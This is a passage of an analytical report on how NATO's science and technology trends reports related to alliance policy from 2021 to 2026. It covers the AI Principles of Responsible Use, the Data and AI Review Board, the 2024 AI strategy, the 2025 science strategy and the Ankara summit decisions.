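- to speed up its adoption and make sure that allies' systems can work together;
- to protect allied AI and the ability to innovate;
- to guard against malicious use by states and others.

The trends report could support the second and fourth of these, since Reding and Eaton had rated AI highly. But by 2021 no ally needed a NATO report to persuade it that AI mattered, and the summary contains no ratings or dates that would suggest it drew on the trends report.

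The most detailed part of the summary is its six Principles of Responsible Use (PRUs). They would apply, for example, if an allied army bought software that picks out tanks in drone footage.

*Lawfulness* means that the army must follow national and international law when it uses the software, including the humanitarian law that protects civilians in war. *Responsibility and accountability* means that the people involved must use care and judgment, and that a human must be clearly answerable for the result. *Explainability and traceability* means that users and reviewers must be able to understand the software well enough to check how it reaches its answers.

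*Reliability* requires the developers to define what the software is for and to test it for that purpose throughout its life. If they tested it only on desert footage, they cannot assume it will work in snow. *Governability* means operators can notice when the software starts marking tractors as tanks, and can switch it off. Under *bias mitigation*, developers should reduce unintended bias in software and data. The summary mentions gender and ethnicity, which matter more for software that identifies people than for a tank detector.

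The principles leave allies a lot of room for interpretation. Systems must be "appropriately" understandable, and the governability principle calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" without defining it. The summary has no separate rule for autonomous weapons. It calls the principles a baseline, and they do not replace any ally's existing commitments. Getting 30 governments to agree probably required such loose wording.

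### Where the principles came from

According to the summary, NATO developed the principles from "Allied approaches and relevant work in applicable international fora", and some allies already had their own. The summary does not name those allies, but its wording points clearly to the United States. The US Defense Department had adopted five principles for AI in February 2020, after its Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended them.

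| NATO, 2021 | US Defense Department, 2020 | Common wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | – | – |
| Responsibility and accountability | Responsible | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| Explainability and traceability | Traceable | methodologies, sources and procedures |
| Reliability | Reliable | "explicit, well-defined" uses; testing over the "entire" life cycle |
| Governability | Governable | "detect and avoid unintended consequences" |
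| Bias mitigation | Equitable | steps to minimise "unintended bias" |

Five of NATO's six principles match the American ones, in places phrase for phrase. Both call for "explicit, well-defined" uses tested across an entire life cycle, wording that two groups of drafters would be unlikely to choose independently, even if both might decide that military AI should be reliable. NATO's main addition is lawfulness, which the Americans had treated as an existing obligation underlying their principles. NATO also put accountability and explainability into the headings and replaced "equitable" with the narrower "bias mitigation".

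The trends report is much less closely related to the principles. Reding and Eaton devote one sentence of their executive summary to the subject, warning that across all eight of their technology areas NATO will find it hard to take "legal, policy, economic and organisational constraints" into account early in development. Their remarks on explainable systems and differing test standards are closer to the principles, but such concerns were common in discussions of military AI at the time.

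The report can't be the origin of the shared phrases either, because the Defense Department adopted them the month before it appeared. Someone in the OCS could still have pointed the drafters to the American text, but the drafters would hardly have needed the help, since a US delegation took part in the negotiations. In July 2021, while NATO was finishing the strategy, Geoană discussed it at a conference held by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. NATO (2021) reported then that the principles would be at the strategy's core.

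### The Data and AI Review Board

In October 2022, defence ministers approved a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the PRUs into practice. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society and may work in any field from computer science to philosophy. The Board is meant to build trust, guide the responsible adoption of AI, and let allies compare their methods (NATO, 2022).

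The Board's first task was to produce practical toolkits, including a certification standard for responsible AI. This would be a process standard, setting out steps for developing and checking a system rather than a score the system must reach. Project leaders in NATO's own bodies would periodically assess their work against the six principles, and those bodies would have to comply with the standard once the Board issued it. The toolkits would be voluntary for national armed forces, which own most of the alliance's weapons. NATO also told the Board not to create unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly.

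The Board met for the first time in February 2023 and began work on the standard. NATO's timeline, which runs to the summer of 2026, does not list a completed standard or any other product of the Board. The Board may have issued guidance internally, and allies may be using it without saying so, but the principles are still much better documented in public than the means of checking whether anyone follows them.

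## The revised technology list, the 2024 AI strategy and the 2025 science strategy, 2022 to 2026

NATO changed its list of priority technologies twice after 2021. In February 2022, defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first annual report on innovation and EDTs, which added two areas: novel materials and manufacturing, and energy and propulsion. A year later they endorsed the second annual report, which added next-generation communications networks and removed data. The list then had nine areas, and it still had nine at the end of November 2026.

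The date of the first change is slightly uncertain. *Science & Technology Trends 2023-2043* (Reding, Martín Blanco and colleagues, 2023) attributes the additions to the leaders' summit in Madrid in June 2022. Both dates may be right, as with the two dates for the 2019 Roadmap.

NATO's reason for dropping data was that it had become part of so much other work that it no longer needed its own heading. In its account of an April 2025 workshop, Wilton Park gives the simpler reason that NATO saw data as mature.

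### The STO's part in the new list

The addition of materials is the closest match between a trends report and a later policy change. Reding and Eaton added materials to the ministers' seven areas in 2020, and ministers adopted it almost two years later under nearly the same name.

The case for energy is weaker. The STO's 2018 workshops had an energy heading, but the 2020 report covered only energy storage, as a part of materials. The STO's research priorities do put propulsion under power and energy, and ministers also paired energy with propulsion. The workshops had a heading for connectivity too, but ministers were already discussing requirements for 5G networks in October 2019, so they had little need for the STO to draw their attention to communications.

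All three additions also had support outside the STO. Reding and colleagues reproduce a US government list of critical technologies that includes advanced materials, manufacturing, energy storage and communications networks. The European Defence Agency had research programmes on materials and energy. Any of several delegations could have proposed the new areas.

The 2023 report is a useful test of the reports' influence because the STO again added an area of its own, electronics and electromagnetics, which includes directed-energy weapons such as lasers. NATO has not adopted this area, even though US lists also included directed energy and microelectronics. The nine areas on NATO's list are the original seven, minus data, plus the three additions.

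Only one of the STO's two extra areas, materials, therefore became official. The STO had not formally proposed either area to ministers, and it presented electronics merely as part of its duty to monitor the wider field. It is plausible that the 2020 report helped materials onto the list, but no public document shows that it did.

The OCS may have had little involvement in the 2023 decision. Its report came out in March 2023, a month after ministers had removed data from the list, but it still counted data among the nine official areas and had no separate chapter on communications networks. The OCS had probably finished most of the text before the decision.

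### New methods in the 2023 report

The 2023 report has two volumes, a summary for policymakers and a much longer account of the evidence. Like earlier editions, it relied on the STO's watch cards, but Reding and colleagues also surveyed the organisation's network of scientists between early September and early November 2022, asking how mature each technology was and when it would be ready for use. About 8% replied, or roughly 400 people.

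Respondents rated only the areas they knew or were interested in, so most areas had fewer than 400 raters. That was still many more people than the handful of experts who would write a card. But many respondents were presumably rating their own fields, and may have been more hopeful about them than outsiders would be.

The other new source was the Science & Technology Ecosystem Analysis Model (STEAM), a software tool that the OCS built with NATO's communications agency. It uses AI to look for patterns in research publications and drew on more than 7 million documents and 200 million abstracts. An early demonstration counted Chinese papers by subject from 2018 to 2021 and identified the institutions that published the most. Another mapped the institutions that Stanford University's researchers worked with.

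A planner could use such counts to spot a field in which a rival was suddenly publishing a lot. But STEAM did not include patents, secret research or papers in languages other than English. Reding describes its results in the foreword as "more indicative than definitive", which seems right.

Reding and colleagues also dropped the rating for public attention, the weakest of the four in 2020, because they had decided it added little to the technology readiness level. They replaced it, roughly, with an assessment of how each technology would affect eight kinds of military capability, such as protecting forces or keeping them supplied. Most of these categories came from NATO's own planning scheme, so the results should have been easier for planners to use.

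The second volume also describes how the 2020 report was used in an online game, which the STO held in February 2021 for more than 200 people from the armed forces, policy-making, procurement, research and industry. They played in groups of eight to fourteen, and each group worked through a military scenario with 27 technology cards derived from the report. The game exposed people who make and carry out policy to the OCS's categories, though Reding and colleagues do not trace any decision to it.

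### Advice on quantum technology and biotechnology

The STO's clearest claim to have contributed to a NATO technology strategy in these years concerns quantum technology, though the trends report was only part of that contribution. According to the NATO Science & Technology Organization's *NATO STO Highlights 2023*, the STO's maritime research centre wrote a quantum strategy with support from the OCS and ACT, then shared it with allies to inform NATO's own quantum strategy, which foreign ministers approved in November 2023.

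In this account of its own work, the STO names a document, the people who received it and the policy it was meant to inform, but does not identify any passage that allies adopted.

In January 2023 the Chief Scientist briefed the Military Committee on synthetic biology, the redesign of living things for practical purposes. That September the OCS and NATO's policy planning unit held a workshop on the ethical and legal problems of biotechnology and human enhancement. Defence ministers endorsed a strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement in April 2024. The workshop gave the OCS a chance to influence that strategy, but there is no public evidence of what officials took from it.

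### The 2024 AI strategy

NATO released a revised AI strategy on 10 July 2024, during its Washington summit. As in 2021, it published only a summary. The six Principles of Responsible Use stayed the same. NATO said that systems that generate text, computer code, images and audio had become powerful and widely available, and that it was "vital" for the alliance to use them as soon as possible.

Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) found that the 2024 summary was longer than the 2021 one and had stronger warnings about disinformation. In 2021 allies had agreed only that national test centres "could" help, but by 2024 they wanted an alliance-wide system for testing and verifying AI, using the centres affiliated with DIANA. The revised strategy also raised concerns that the world might run short of good public data for training AI and that the computing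 involved uses a lot of energy.

The 2023 trends report contains something related to each of these points, though often not much.

| Subject in the 2024 strategy | Related material in the 2023 report |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | Deepfakes and making images from text, in a list of fifteen applications |
| Disinformation | Automated disinformation, in the same list |
| Testing | Unreliable performance in new situations; certification of AI, as a topic that STO specialists suggested |
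| Shortage of public data | Lack of military data for training |
| Energy use | "Green AI", in a European list of emerging topics |

These are weak matches. Even the data problems differ, since Reding and colleagues were concerned that armed forces lacked suitable data of their own, while the strategy described a risk that public data might run out.

ChatGPT is a much simpler explanation for the revision. OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022, a few weeks after the STO's survey closed. The OCS knew about generative AI, and used an image generator to illustrate the 2023 report, but it had collected most of its evidence before the technology became a political issue. NATO attributed the update to recent advances such as generative AI. By the time of the update, the US Defense Department had been running a task force on the subject for almost a year.

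The report's most distinctive forecast about AI is also missing from the strategy. Reding and colleagues saw a weak signal that problems with AI's methods could lead to another "AI winter" in five to ten years. The strategy's summary instead describes capabilities evolving "at an ever more rapid pace", and progress has sped up since. The drafters evidently did not build on the forecast, though they may have read and rejected it.

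A separate STO study is a more likely source of advice. In 2023, the year before the revision, the STO completed a von Kármán Horizon Scan on AI, in which experts from nine allied and partner countries examined five military uses. They warned that AI systems could be biased, hard to explain and unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, and recommended clear management structures to keep humans accountable. They then discussed their findings with several NATO bodies, including the Data and AI Review Board. The scan and the revision covered some of the same topics, but most of the experts' concerns were already in the principles that allies had adopted in 2021.

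### The 2025 report and its six trends

The fourth trends report, published in spring 2025, is a different kind of document. Earlier editions had a section for each technology. The NATO Science and Technology Organization instead organised this one around six "macro trends" that connect technology with politics, economics and society:

- *Evolving competition areas*: rivalry between states spreads further into space, cyberspace and hostile acts short of war.
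- *The race for AI and quantum superiority*: countries compete for talent, data and energy as well as for the technologies.
- *The biotechnology revolution*: synthetic biology improves medicine and farming, but also makes biological weapons easier to produce.
- *The resource divide*: climate change and demand for scarce minerals widen the gap between rich and poor countries.
- *Fragmenting public trust*: AI makes false information cheaper to produce and harder to recognise.
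- *Technology integration and dependencies*: armed forces rely more on private companies and find it harder to make their systems work together.

Each chapter ends with "choices for leadership". The chapter on AI and quantum, for example, suggests that allies without a national quantum strategy consider writing one. Such suggestions are more useful to a minister than readiness levels are, but less useful to someone deciding which radar to buy. The public report has no equivalent of the 2020 tables. A second, classified volume contains recommendations on equipping forces for future wars. If the 2025 report influences military planning, it will probably be through that volume.

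By this time, policy was also influencing the reports. The biotechnology chapter cites NATO's 2024 strategies on AI and biotechnology as examples of how governments can promote responsible use.

The report devotes one sentence to human-level artificial general intelligence, predicting that if anyone develops it, its effects will be "even more revolutionary" than those of generative AI. It does not discuss when that might happen or what NATO should do about it. This was too little for a twenty-year outlook, even in 2025. By late 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades and were doing a growing share of AI companies' own research. The prediction that generative AI would transform research has held up well, but the report needed at least one scenario in which such progress continued.

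The report has attracted little detailed criticism in public. The fullest critique, *A Critical View Of NATO’s Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045*, appeared in *The Defence Horizon Journal*. It is not a strong source, because its author used an AI model to help structure and polish the text, and its footnotes date the report to 2023. But readers can check its main objections against the report.

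The objection that the methods are opaque is correct. The 2025 report's methodology section takes up about half a page. It mentions "multiple surveys", open sources, two workshops and "AI-enabled tools", but not how many experts replied, how the OCS chose them or what the tools did. The OCS had provided such details in the 2023 edition, which gave the response rate, the survey dates and the sources behind STEAM. The 2025 report includes a chart that scores each trend's impact on NATO from 0 to 10, but readers cannot tell how many people produced the scores.

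The charge of technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by itself and society merely reacts, is much less convincing, because the report repeatedly describes influence in both directions. One of its key judgements is that geopolitical competition "will fuel future S&T development", and it argues that regulation will help determine whether poorer countries benefit from AI. The critique also says the report overlooks the need for specialised training in quantum technology, although the report calls talent "a key battleground". The critique's complaint that the report neglects sudden breaks with the past, such as the arrival of superintelligence, is more convincing.

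### The 2025 science strategy

On 5 June 2025, defence ministers endorsed a new Science and Technology Strategy to replace the one from 2018. NATO (2025) said in its announcement that the strategy takes account of the macro trends in the STO's 2025–2045 report, which had come out a few months earlier. This is the most explicit public link between a trends report and a NATO policy.

The strategy applies to all the NATO bodies that carry out or use research, from the STO to the intelligence committees. NATO (2025) sets them three goals. *Anticipate and Invest* means identifying the scientific fields that will matter, then attracting experts in them and paying for their work. *Safeguard and Protect* means keeping rivals from stealing research or interfering with it, while leaving science as open as possible. *Orchestrate and Energise* means getting these bodies to share information and bringing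 researchers together with the soldiers who will use their results. The published strategy has no budget or deadlines, though it states that rapid adoption needs resources and coordination at a level NATO does not yet have.

Some of this fits the trends report well. Both documents emphasise research security and raise the choice between a few expensive weapons and large numbers of cheap ones. The announcement also gives AI, quantum and biotechnologies as examples of fields for investment, and these are the subjects of the report's second and third macro trends. The published strategy, however, does not mention any of these three fields or the trends report by name.

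The 2025 science strategy shares some sentences with the trends report. It opens with the same words that Bryan Wells, then Chief Scientist, used in his foreword to the report to describe science and technology: "the bedrock of our modern society, ensuring our prosperity and driving our progress". Both texts also contain the promise of an alliance that is "robust, resilient, and ready to respond to any threat".

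The shared phrases are not a coincidence, but they do not show that the report persuaded ministers. Thirty-two governments usually need more than a few months to negotiate a strategy, so Wells may have taken the sentences from a draft. The strategy has the STO's name and address on its back page, and the same office most likely had a large part in writing both documents.

NATO's acknowledgement is therefore good evidence that the people who prepared the strategy knew the report and wanted readers to connect the two. It does not show that the report changed any of the strategy's goals. The scientists could also expect to influence this strategy more than the other policies, because it deals with how NATO organises science.

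### Rapid adoption and the Ankara summit

The leaders made a more far-reaching decision later that month, when they endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan at their summit in The Hague. The plan aims to get new technological products into allied armed forces within 24 months. It covers faster national purchasing, a greater willingness to accept risk, and NATO approval standards that let one ally trust a product another has tested. NATO traces the plan to its 2024 annual report on EDTs, a policy document separate from the STO's trends series.

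The leaders went further at Ankara in July 2026. They agreed to publish a combined statement of what allies need to buy, to appeal for private investment and to set up the "NATO Engine", which is meant to help companies use civilian factories for defence production. They also launched NATO's Drone Edge, a programme with more than $40 billion for counter-drone equipment over five years. It aims to increase the number of drone operators fivefold by the end of 2027.

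The trends reports had covered drones since 2017, and the 2025 edition discussed both cheap, expendable systems and dependence on private industry. But a twenty-year forecast is of limited help in deciding what to buy within two years. The Ankara decisions have more obvious explanations than anything in the reports. The war in Ukraine had shown what large numbers of drones could do, and allies had promised in 2025 to raise defence spending to 5% of GDP and needed ways to spend the money.

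The STO also has competition in foresight from the Digital Policy Committee, which oversees its own Strategic Foresight Analysis framework. Analysts use an AI-assisted toolkit to monitor new digital technologies, and allies receive regular briefings with a selection of promising products to consider. The framework is narrower than a trends report, but the committee overseeing it leads on AI, quantum and communications networks, three of the nine official areas.

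The OCS has since turned to a single subject, attempts to change how people think and behave in a conflict. Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare* (2026) drew attention to the Chief Scientist's report on this, released in December 2025. Girodano (2026), who had worked on NATO's first studies of the subject from 2018, called the report a "timely acknowledgment" in *Cognitive Warfare 2026*. The report appeared under a new Chief Scientist, Steen Søndergaard, who took over from Wells in July 2025. He had previously run Denmark's defence research centre and advised the country's military procurement organisation, according to NATO's *Mr Steen Søndergaard* (2025).
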